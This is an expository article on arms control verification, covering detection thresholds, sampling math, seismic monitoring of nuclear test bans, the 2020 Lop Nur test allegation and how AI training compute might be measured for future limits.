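# Detection coverage and verification in arms control, from nuclear tests to AI training runs

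## How monitoring becomes verification

Arms control agreements limit states' weapons or military activities. Some cap the number of missiles each side may deploy, some ban nuclear tests, and others outlaw whole classes of weapon. The parties are usually rivals, so each wants its own evidence that the other is complying. Verification means judging that evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union began writing provisions for it into agreements in the late 1950s. The methods have since ranged from seismometers thousands of kilometres from a test site to inspectors posted outside a missile factory. How much assurance an agreement gives depends on which places these methods cover, how small a breach they can detect, and how soon they can detect it.

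In the 2020s, the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models became a new candidate for such limits. Training occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and some researchers and company heads want states to limit or slow it. In the newsletter article *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) ask how anyone would know whether rival firms and governments were honouring an agreement to do so. Both men come from nuclear policy. In their reading, politics obstructed nuclear verification more than technology did. They caution AI writers against confusing an international agency's checks on civilian nuclear material with the checks that states make on each other's arms.

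### From data to a judgement

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement does. Verification means judging from that information whether the party is complying. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* places that judgement at the political level. A government can have excellent monitoring and still fail to reach a judgement, or reach the wrong one.

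*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, divides the process into five parts, beginning with the language of the treaty. Without an agreed description of what is forbidden, analysts have nothing to compare their data with. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited American and Russian deployed strategic warheads but contained no agreed definition of them. Each side announced a number of its own choosing, and neither could confirm the other's. DeSutter (2009), a former head of the State Department's verification bureau, similarly argues that even very intrusive inspections do little good if policymakers cannot decide whether an activity is permitted.

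The next part is the monitoring itself. States rely heavily on national technical means, which are their own remote sensors and intelligence systems, such as satellites and radars. They operate these without the other side's help and would do so even without a treaty. On-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit under agreed rules, happen only where a treaty provides for them. Analysts then sort the information, compare sources and try to resolve contradictions, though some usually remain. In the fourth part, evaluation, political leaders decide whether the findings amount to compliance or violation. In the fifth, resolution, they decide whether to ask for an explanation, demand a correction, build up their own forces or leave the treaty. The United States assesses the technical and political parts in separate documents. According to The Foreign Service Journal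 (2009), the State Department sends the Senate a formal assessment of verification with each treaty, while the intelligence agencies write an assessment of monitoring.

In 1987, American agencies drew opposite conclusions from the same data about whether the Soviet Union had violated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials had to infer the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, correcting for the difference in rock between the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and the American one in Nevada. According to Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, six agencies split evenly. The State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA did not think a violation was likely; the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the Secretary of Defense did. President Reagan broke the tie and charged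 the Soviet Union with a "likely" violation. Direct measurements at Semipalatinsk in 1988 supported a larger correction, and President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on the question, thinks that politics drove the original finding, because it eased the pressure on Washington to accept a complete test ban. The reversal is not in doubt, but his account of motives needs some caution because he took part in the dispute.

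### What a signal establishes

Detecting an event means establishing that something happened. Locating it means finding where, identifying it means establishing what it was, and attributing it means establishing who was responsible. Monitors can succeed at some of these and fail at others. The operators of several seismic stations may detect a tremor and use differences in arrival time to locate it to within some kilometres, but still be unable to tell whether it was a small earthquake or a bomb. That uncertainty was behind the 1963 argument, recounted in War on the Rocks, over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. Monitors could also identify an explosion under the open ocean as nuclear without knowing which of several suspects was responsible.

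Misidentified events can look like hostile acts. In 1975, reports circulated that the Soviet Union was trying to blind American satellites with an energy beam. The sensors had detected real sources of intense light, which analysts later identified as large fires from broken natural gas pipelines.

The same distinctions apply to AI. The article in War on the Rocks treats a hidden cluster of chips as a problem of detection, but a large computation divided among several firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. In the second case, monitors might know about every building and still fail to notice that the work inside them is part of a single computation.

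### Thresholds and false alarms

A detection threshold is the smallest activity that a system detects with a stated probability. The threshold means little without that probability, because no sensor detects everything above a certain size and nothing below it. Detection probability is the chance that monitors notice a violation of a given size within a given time. A false alarm is a signal that monitors mistake for a violation.

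Sensitivity and false alarms rise together. Suppose a station scores every event for how suspicious it looks. Innocent events average 0 and violations average 3, and the scores in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, so the two curves overlap. If the operators set the alarm at a score of 2, it goes off for 84% of violations and 2.3% of innocent events. If they lower it to 1, it goes off for 98% of violations and 16% of innocent events. With 1,000 innocent events a year, the lower setting detects about 14 percentage points more of the violations but raises the number of false alarms from 23 to 159. If there is only one violation a year, about one alarm in 160 is real at that setting.

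Moving the alarm level cannot remove this tradeoff, because the curves still overlap. A better sensor helps by separating the curves, and so does a second look by a different method. American early-warning satellites of the 1970s took a second look with a television camera. When their infrared telescopes picked up a heat source that might be the exhaust of a missile launch, the camera turned toward it automatically so that people on the ground could see what it was. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman describe this arrangement in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper they wrote for a mock Senate hearing at Ohio State University. An on-site inspection can also serve as a second look, but a treaty that allows only a handful a year limits how many alarms inspectors can follow up. Each unfounded accusation also reduces trust.

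A coverage gap is a place, time, size or type of activity that a monitoring system does not reliably observe. It may be the hours between satellite passes, the inside of a building, or an explosion too small to stand out from background noise. In several later cases, the most troublesome gap is the undeclared site, a facility that its owner has not reported under an agreement.

### Two formulas

Inspectors who cannot examine everything can examine a random sample. Let *f* be the share of items in violation, and let the inspectors pick *n* items at random. Each pick misses the violation with probability 1 − *f*. All *n* picks miss it with probability (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of catching at least one violation is

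1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10% of the items are in violation, 30 checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of catching at least one. The total number of items hardly matters as long as it is large. In a small stock, where inspectors do not check the same item twice, the chance is slightly higher. With 10 bad items among 100, it is about 98% for 30 checks.

Small violations are harder to detect, and the cheater chooses *f*, the fraction of items in violation. If *f* is 1%, the same 30 checks have only a 26% chance of finding a violation, and reaching 95% takes 299 checks. If *f* is 0.1%, it takes 2,995 checks.

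The formula also rests on three assumptions. The inspected party must be unable to predict or steer the selection. The inspectors must recognise a violation when they see one; if they do so only 80% of the time, the 96% in the example falls to about 92%. Lastly, the violating items must be on the list from which the inspectors draw. Random checks can give strong evidence about declared sites but none about undeclared ones. If a missile is kept in an unreported barn, *f* is zero, and so is the chance of detection, however many declared missiles the inspectors count.

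The other formula combines different methods. If method 1 detects a violation with probability *p*₁, method 2 with probability *p*₂ and so on, and if their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

If three methods have a 30%, 40% and 50% chance of detecting a violation, the probability that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the chance of detection is 79%. Milburn and Watman used this reasoning to defend the SALT II treaty. A new strategic weapon, they wrote, has to pass through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and American intelligence had a fair to excellent chance of detecting each stage except research. Even at a pessimistic 50% per stage, the probability that a secret programme would go undetected through the other four was only 0.06.

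Their multiplication is correct, but it assumes that the methods are independent, which is rarely true in practice. Cloud hampers every optical satellite at once. A tunnel that hides production from one satellite hides it from the rest, and a government that is good at concealing tests is probably good at concealing factories. Suppose the violator hides so well in half of all cases that none of the three methods works, while in the other half their chances of detection are 60%, 80% and 100%. Their average chances are still 30%, 40% and 50%, but the combined chance is now 50%, no better than the best method alone.

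Dependence can also run the other way, when one method works just where another fails. Milburn and Watman point out that radar works through cloud and infrared sensors work at night, when ordinary cameras struggle. The true combined figure could therefore be higher or lower than 79%. Anyone who quotes such a figure should explain what could make all the methods fail together, and an adversary has good reason to look for such a weakness.

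### How much is enough

No treaty offers certainty, so governments have had to decide what chance of missing a violation they will accept. Experts came to avoid the word "verifiability" because it suggested an absolute. A Congressional Research Service (1982) paper reports that they referred instead to the "adequacy" of verification and graded their confidence in it from high to very low.

The "adequate" standard dates from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, which produced the first limits on American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. Woolf defines it as high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. President Carter made the same promise, without the word "adequate", in *Remarks at the Annual Convention of the American Newspaper Publishers Association* (Carter, 1979), two months before he signed SALT II.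 He said that no significant violation could escape detection and that the United States would discover any cheating that affected its security "in time for us to respond fully". He based this on the size of what the treaty limited, since submarines take years to build, missile silos are large, and bombers need major airfields. He was less comfortable about missile modernisation, where the loss of American observation stations in Iran had weakened part of the monitoring.

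Two ideas in that promise recur in almost every later case. A significant violation is one large enough to change the other side's security. Timely detection comes early enough for the other side to respond before the violator gains from the breach. The sampling formula also works for time, if the chance of detection is the same and independent each year. A monitor with a 20% chance each year has an 89% chance of detecting a ten-year weapons program before the weapon is finished, but only a 20% chance if the program takes one year.

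Reagan administration officials rejected "adequate" verification as too lax and asked for "effective" verification. According to Woolf, they believed that the Soviet Union broke treaty provisions even when it gained no military advantage, and that tolerating this was politically harmful. They therefore wanted to detect minor violations too. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* made the critics' case more harshly, arguing that detection had not deterred the Soviets and that their violations were often militarily significant.

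Yet Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, used a definition close to Carter's when he defended the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. In testimony that Hafemeister quotes, Nitze told senators that if the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would detect it in time to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's test for a later treaty and restored the tougher element by adding that monitors should also be able to detect patterns of marginal violations.

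In a December 1987 address, preserved in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF* (1988), Nitze conceded that under his standard the Soviets might still hide a missile somewhere on their territory. Only inspections anywhere, at any time and without a right of refusal could offer hope of ruling that out, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in the United States. But he argued that the Soviets could not keep a hidden force that mattered, because testing the missiles, training troops to use them and maintaining their bases would expose it. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, similarly told the Senate that a country could hide a few weapons but not an effective military force, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

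This defence is sensible as long as a weapon needs testing, crews and bases to be useful, but it would be much weaker for something that works at once and in small numbers. People also disagree about what counts as "significant". The Heritage paper counted missile-tracking radars among the gravest Soviet violations, while Hafemeister calls the best known of them, at Krasnoyarsk, a clear breach with no military significance for shooting down American missiles. Allan Krass, in a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concluded that military significance was nevertheless the only standard that could keep a verification system working, because a system that treats every breach as equally grave does not survive the political tension it creates. He also observed that officials often voice doubts about verification when they object to the agreement itself.

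### Units of AI compute

Limits on AI computation need their own units. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and a training run is the computation that produces or improves the model by adjusting those numbers. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, often written as a power of ten. The work takes place in AI data centres, buildings full of chips made for this arithmetic, with fast links between them and heavy power and cooling equipment. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or roughly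 a kilowatt including its share of the server, network and cooling, so 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need about 290 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Ten times as many would need 29 days and about 100 megawatts, which makes the site easier to find but leaves monitors far less time to find it.

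## Nuclear test bans and the limits of seismic detection

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and seismometers can record the shaking thousands of kilometres away, so monitors outside a country can detect its tests if the explosions are large enough. Governments have argued since 1958 about how large an explosion must be to be detected.

### The Geneva network and the 1963 deadlock

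In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to design a monitoring network for a complete test ban. They proposed 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. They thought this network could usually detect and identify underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, the energy of 5,000 tonnes of TNT. Each year, 20 to 100 earthquakes of equivalent size would still look like possible explosions, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

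The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons called Rainier. The United States fired several more in Nevada that October, and their signals were weaker than the Geneva report had assumed, so the proposed network would have left many more events unexplained. In 1959, American negotiators presented the theory that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The National Academy of Sciences' *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002), part of a study of the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), still treats this as the best known method of evasion.

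More unexplained seismic events meant more inspections, which the Soviet Union regarded as licensed espionage. The United States first asked for about twenty a year on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it had lowered its request to seven, while the Soviet Union offered three, and neither side would move further.

Suppose that monitors had recorded 100 unexplained events a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have had a 14% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have had a 31% chance. Inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, which would have raised both chances. Still, neither quota would have given much assurance unless seismologists could first narrow the list of suspicious events.

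The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where the nuclear powers trusted their own national technical means to detect violations. It avoided the problem of detecting underground tests by not banning them. The treaty provided for no international monitors or inspections. Testing moved underground and continued for decades.

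### Measuring the 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground tests below 150 kilotons. Explosions of that size were easy to detect, but monitors now had to measure yield, the energy an explosion releases, from the strength of its seismic waves.

Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic scale. One unit more means ten times the ground motion, and 0.3 units more means about twice. For explosions packed tightly into hard rock, which specialists call tamped, the National Academy of Sciences gives this relation between magnitude *m* and yield *Y* in kilotons:

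*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

The formula relating an explosion's yield to its seismic magnitude comes from studies of Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Its factor is 0.75 rather than 1 because testers usually bury larger devices deeper, where less of the energy turns into seismic waves. The formula gives a magnitude of about 6.1 for a 150-kiloton explosion.

The constant 4.45 depends on the site. The hot rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs more seismic energy than the old, cold rock under Semipalatinsk, so a Soviet explosion produced a larger magnitude abroad than an American one of equal yield. An analyst who set the constant 0.3 too low would have estimated a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 380 kilotons. Such errors led to the American charge of a "likely" Soviet violation in the 1980s.

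The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 gave both governments a way to check the constant used to convert seismic magnitude to yield. American scientists went to Semipalatinsk and Soviet scientists to Nevada, and each team measured one of the host's explosions at close range. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole beside the device. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up as it spread through the rock, and instruments at the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened. The speed of a shock wave close to an explosion depends mainly on the yield and rock type, and hardly at all on the geology between the test site and a distant seismometer. Seismologists could therefore calculate the constant for that site from the yield measured with the cable and the magnitude recorded by stations abroad. Both governments ratified the 1974 treaty in 1990, after adding a protocol that allowed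 such measurements.

The constant can differ between test sites. The Academy puts it at about 4.25 for the northern test area on Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Union's Arctic site, so a given magnitude there means nearly twice the yield it would at Semipalatinsk.

### How seismologists map a network's coverage

The CTBT, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. A provisional organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, is building the treaty's International Monitoring System. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. Fifty of the planned stations form the primary seismic network, which sends data to Vienna continuously; 45 of these were certified at the end of 2025. Another 120 are auxiliary seismic stations, which send data on request. The remaining stations detect sound waves in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, or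 sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

Seismologists can calculate the smallest event that such a network will detect at any point on the map. They start with a single station. Its seismometer always records some background motion from wind, waves and traffic, and a signal has to stand out from that noise. The signal also weakens on its way from the source. For station *i*, the smallest detectable magnitude is roughly

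*mᵢ* = log₁₀(*s* × *Nᵢ*) + *Q*(*dᵢ*)

where *Nᵢ* is the noise at the station, *s* is how many times stronger than the noise a signal must be, and *Q*(*dᵢ*) is a correction for the loss over the distance *dᵢ*. Seismologists estimate the correction from past earthquakes and explosions. The loss is uneven. According to the Academy, waves that travel through the deep Earth lose little strength between about 2,000 and 9,000 kilometres, whereas waves that stay in the crust are stronger within about 1,200 kilometres but much harder to interpret.

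One station is rarely enough to locate an event usefully, so the standard requirement is three. The network's threshold at a given point is therefore that of the third most sensitive station. Suppose five stations could detect events at some point down to magnitudes 2.6, 3.1, 3.4, 3.9 and 4.0. The network's threshold there is 3.4. If the most sensitive station breaks down, the threshold rises to 3.9. By the formula above, this raises the smallest detectable explosion in hard rock from 40 to 185 tonnes.

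A full calculation uses the probability that each station will record an event. If three stations each have a 90% chance of recording it, and their failures are independent, all three record it 73% of the time. A fourth station of the same quality raises the chance of at least three recordings to 95%. Analysts repeat the calculation for a grid of points around the world and draw contour lines through points with the same detection threshold.

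Better stations also lower the contours. Many primary stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several square kilometres. A computer shifts the sensors' records in time and adds them together, which strengthens the signal while much of the noise cancels out. Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the theoretical gain is the square root of the number of sensors. Real arrays gain less, but in theory 16 sensors can detect signals a quarter as strong as one sensor can, or about 0.6 magnitude units lower.

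The detection threshold changes all the time as stations fail and earthquakes shake the ground under them, so a map based on average noise shows only average conditions. The data centre in Vienna therefore recalculates the threshold from the actual records, using a method that Kværna, Johansen and colleagues describe in *Interactive Event Detection Assessment of the International Monitoring System*. Every ten seconds, a program estimates the smallest event that at least three primary stations would detect with 90% confidence.

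On 29 July 2025 an earthquake of magnitude 8.8, the largest anywhere since 2011, struck off Kamchatka in the Russian Far East. The earthquake and its aftershocks raised the detection threshold at the epicentre for several hours. In March 2025 a much smaller earthquake, of magnitude 6.5 near the Arctic island of Jan Mayen, significantly raised the threshold at four former test sites for about half an hour. Having many stations helps less during a large earthquake, because its waves reach all of them and make them more likely to miss the same explosion.

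To hide a nuclear test behind an earthquake, a government would need a device waiting in a sealed tunnel, perhaps for months, and a crew ready to fire within minutes of a suitable earthquake. The National Academy of Sciences thinks this has become much harder, since even the largest distant earthquakes do not reliably mask the higher-frequency waves that nearby stations record. Kværna and colleagues suggest using the same data to calculate how large an event could have escaped detection at a given place and time. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation that developed the method, was already applying it to the Chinese test site in its *Site-Specific Threshold Monitoring (SSTM) applied to the Lop Nor test site* (2002).

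### Five hundred tonnes or a few tens

The CTBTO says its network can detect a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes or more. But the National Academy of Sciences calculated in 2002 that the completed primary network would detect tamped explosions of 30 to 60 tonnes in most of Europe, Asia and northern Africa.

Part of the spread comes from converting magnitude into yield. For small explosions at a fixed depth, the Academy offers a second relation, *m* = 4.4 + log₁₀ *Y*. The two agree closely near one kiloton and diverge below it:

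| Magnitude | Yield in tonnes, larger tests buried deeper (first relation) | Yield in tonnes, fixed depth (second relation) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 460 | 630 |
| 4.0 | 250 | 400 |
| 3.5 | 55 | 125 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 40 |
| 2.75 | 5 | 22 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 13 |

Five hundred tonnes corresponds to about magnitude 4.1 or 4.2, while the Academy's figure of 30 to 60 tonnes corresponds to 3.0 to 3.25. That is a tenfold difference in ground motion, too large for the choice of formula to explain.

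Geography explains some of the difference between the Academy's figure and the CTBTO's. A figure for the whole world has to hold where stations are sparse, while the Academy's applies to well-covered continents and assumed a finished network. Another reason is that identifying an event takes a stronger signal than detecting it. The Academy's rule of thumb for waves from distant sources is about half a magnitude unit more. If the network can detect about 100 tonnes, the Academy's round figure for overall capability, then by the first relation it can identify about 460 tonnes. That is close to the CTBTO's number, although the match may be a coincidence. The Academy adds that for waves from nearby sources the two thresholds may be almost the same.

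Actual catalogues are also less complete than the calculated maps predict. Kitov counted the events that the Vienna data centre listed between 2003 and 2025 in a region that includes western China. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a fairly regular proportion, so a shortfall of small events means that analysts are missing some. The shortfall began at about magnitude 4.0, equivalent to an explosive yield of 250 to 400 tonnes. The network was still growing during those years and the magnitude scales differ, but for that region the record is closer to the CTBTO's cautious figure than to the Academy's map.

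Seismologists can detect much smaller explosions at well-studied sites by searching the data for a close match to an earlier event's waveform. This technique, called cross-correlation, works because two explosions at nearly the same place produce nearly the same waveform at a given station, and it can find signals too weak to see in the raw record. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate by two specialists at an American weapons laboratory that cross-correlation could reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites. At a new site, analysts have no earlier waveform to match.

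According to the Academy, continuously analyzing data from the network's 120 auxiliary stations would lower the detection threshold by about 0.25 magnitude units across Europe, Asia and North Africa, and by half a unit in Iran.

At lower magnitudes, analysts have more false alarms to sort out. The Academy counts about 7,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, and about 60,000 of magnitude 3 or more. Mines add many thousands of small blasts. Analysts can dismiss events that lie deep underground or far out under the ocean. For others, they compare types of wave. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake is a sideways slip along a fault and produces stronger shear waves. A shallow earthquake also produces surface waves six to eight times larger than those of an equally strong explosion, but below about magnitude 4 these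 are usually too weak to measure at a distance. Ratios between waves recorded nearby work down to magnitude 3 in many regions. Below that, identifying a single event can take months, as it did when seismologists studied an event of about magnitude 2.5 near Novaya Zemlya on 31 December 1992 and eventually identified it as an earthquake.

Some past tests escaped notice. Western seismologists used distant stations to document most of the 340 underground explosions at Semipalatinsk as they happened. When Central Asian archives opened after the Soviet collapse, records from closer stations revealed 26 more, most of them below a kiloton. In May 1998 India announced two sub-kiloton tests that no available station had detected. Nearby stations had clearly recorded a larger Indian explosion two days earlier, so any signals from the announced pair must have been at least 500 times weaker. The devices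 may have produced very little yield, or the tests may not have taken place as described.

Seismic monitoring cannot enforce the treaty against the smallest explosions. The ban covers any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small, and an experiment just over that line may release less energy than a quarry blast. Liang writes that the negotiating states all understood the ban this way. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, argue in effect that the treaty contains no agreed definition and that the line is hard to draw in a laboratory. According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told reporters in April 2026 that his organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes.

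### Muffling an explosion

A tamped explosion melts and crushes the rock around it, which produces strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the hot gas expands and presses on the walls without breaking them, and much less energy passes into the ground. This effect is called decoupling, and the decoupling factor is how many times smaller it makes the seismic signal.

The United States used a salt dome in Mississippi to test whether detonating a nuclear device inside a cavity would weaken its seismic signal. In 1964 a tamped 5.3-kiloton explosion, Salmon, melted out a cavity about 34 metres across. Two years later the United States detonated a 0.38-kiloton device, Sterling, inside that cavity. Seismometers recorded a signal about 70 times weaker than a tamped explosion of the same yield would have produced.

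A tamped one-kiloton test in hard rock has a magnitude of about 4.4, which the network can easily detect. Dividing the ground motion by 70 lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85, to roughly 2.6. At a distant station, the signal resembles that of a tamped explosion of about 14 tonnes. Three stations would probably not detect it, and even if they did, the signal would be hard to distinguish from an earthquake's.

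Repeating this in secret with a larger device would be harder. The National Academy of Sciences calculates that fully decoupling one kiloton in salt at a depth of a kilometre requires a spherical cavity about 25 metres in radius, whose walls must hold gas at 150 times atmospheric pressure. The volume must grow in proportion to the yield, so ten kilotons would require some 650,000 cubic metres, and the builders would have to hide the salt they removed. They would also have to predict the yield accurately. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity that could fully decouple only about three. The cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded an event of magnitude 4.1. Kitov describes a decoupled Soviet explosion in a cavity at Azgir, apparently the same one, as hidden from seismic stations outside the country,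 but the Academy's account is more specific and more persuasive.

Nobody has published results from a decoupled nuclear explosion in hard rock, which is much more common than thick salt. According to Liang, the National Academies in a 2012 report expected decoupling factors of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. Long tunnels are easier to dig than spheres, but Kitov puts the factor for chemical explosions in tunnel-like cavities at about 5 to 10. Cracks also let radioactive gas escape, and a radionuclide station downwind can detect it however weak the seismic signal is. According to Russian accounts that the National Academies cite, all underground tests at Novaya Zemlya and about half of those at Semipalatinsk released some radioactivity.

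A tester could instead hide an explosion behind a mine blast. Miners usually fire many small charges in sequence, which shakes the ground less than one big charge. The Academy estimates that a nuclear device hidden this way could have at most about a tenth of the blast's total yield, unless the tester also decoupled it. A single chemical charge big enough to hide a larger device would attract attention because such charges are rare.

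The Academy concluded in 2002 that nobody could reliably hide a test of more than one or two kilotons. A smaller test could still be a significant violation, because it may be useful to a country that already has nuclear weapons. According to the 2012 report that Liang summarises, explosions below 100 tonnes could be used for safety tests and to develop simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton could help to improve or validate some implosion designs. A country building its first weapon would have more trouble hiding a test, since decoupling requires a confident prediction of the yield.

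### The events of 22 June 2020

On 22 June 2020, an International Monitoring System station in eastern Kazakhstan recorded a faint disturbance from the direction of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, more than 700 kilometres away. The recording had no public significance until 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on the day of the recording and had used decoupling to conceal it. He also said that China had been preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. In October 2025, President Trump had ordered new nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries.

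The CTBTO (2026) first replied on the same day. Floyd stated that the network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said the event had occurred at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time with a magnitude of 2.75. In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. It said that both were far below 500 tonnes and that the data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

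Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd first denied any suspicious detection and then announced two events. The wording of the two statements may explain the change. The first ruled out events that looked like a nuclear test, while the second described faint signals at a specified minute that didn't resemble any particular kind of event. The network's procedures would not normally have picked out these signals, because only one station had recorded them clearly and the bulletin in Vienna normally requires three.

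Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything other than an explosion. Ben Dando, who heads seismology and verification at NORSAR, was less sure. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he said that the ratio between types of wave fit an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event remained possible. NORSAR made the same point in a statement that Liang quotes. Strong compressional waves can come from an explosion or from an earthquake that sends most of its shear waves in another direction. Data from stations on several sides of the event could distinguish the two.

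The pair of shocks is ambiguous too. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) mentions that an underground explosion can produce a second shock when its cavity collapses, and that earthquakes can also come in close pairs. A collapse should happen where the explosion did, but the coordinates that the CTBTO published for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi estimates that both are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. Either the events were separate or the location errors are larger than the distance between them. With so few data, large errors are likely, in which case the coordinates neither support the American claim nor count much against it.

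Estimates of the supposed explosion's size depend on how China is assumed to have carried it out. Osugi reports a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes for a tamped explosion, which overlaps the 5 to 22 tonnes that the Academy's two relations give for magnitude 2.75. Decoupling in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40 would raise the true yield to between 60 and 600 tonnes, and the factor of 70 seen in salt could raise it to about 1,000. The type of rock therefore matters a great deal, but sources describe it differently. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the area suitable for decoupling because it includes a salt lake. Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock, where decoupling works less well. A salt lake at the surface does not mean there is thick salt at the depth of a test tunnel, so the lower factors seem safer to assume.

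Small events are common in this part of China. Kitov reprocessed three days of the network's data, using past events as templates, and found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggests mining and other industrial work. Software produced this list, and no analyst had reviewed it. Kitov also did not yet know the time Yeaw would give, so his study neither confirms nor refutes the accusation. It does show how much activity the official bulletin leaves out. The bulletin listed only one of the 30, an event of magnitude 3.87.

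A larger event is far easier to judge. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) could compare the waves from a magnitude 4.8 earthquake near the test site with those of past tests and past earthquakes, and found that they resembled those of the earthquakes. The comparison is much harder for the 2020 event. The ten tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to a column from the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Even the weakest moved the ground about 140 times as much as the 2020 event.

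Satellite images provide little evidence of whether China tested. Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. China could have tested in another part of the large site, or in the same tunnels without disturbing anything visible from above. Osugi points out that no government has announced detecting radioactive gas or particles, but a well-contained test of a few tonnes might release none.

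Some who find the seismic evidence inconclusive still take the accusation seriously. The German research institute SWP, in *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*, faults China for offering no convincing alternative explanation and advises the German government to consider that the test happened and that there may have been others. American intelligence agencies believe there was a series of tests, according to a Washington Post report cited in UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*. Any evidence the agencies have from intercepted communications or human sources could be much stronger than the seismic record, but outsiders cannot assess it.

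Records from China's own seismometers, which are closer to Lop Nur than the station in Kazakhstan, could help settle the question. Data from several of them would narrow down the location and show whether the ground first moved outward in every direction, as it does in an explosion. The United States could also publish more of its analysis. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with chemical explosives meant to help identify decoupled tests, the kind China is accused of conducting. Comparing the 2020 event with such experiments may strengthen or weaken the case, but new analysis cannot add data from stations that were not recording at the time. Because chemical and nuclear explosions produce the same seismic waves, proof that the event was nuclear would have to come from radioactive material,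 most likely at the site.

### Inspectors on the ground

The treaty allows any member state to request an on-site inspection in such a case, but 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council would have to approve it. The council would have 96 hours to decide, and inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. The deadlines are short because the evidence fades. The collapsing cavity causes tiny aftershocks for only days or weeks. Radioactive gases seep up through cracks, but xenon-133 loses half its activity in about five days and argon-37 in 35. Inspectors could fly over the area, set up seismometers, sample soil and gas, and later ask the council for permission to drill.

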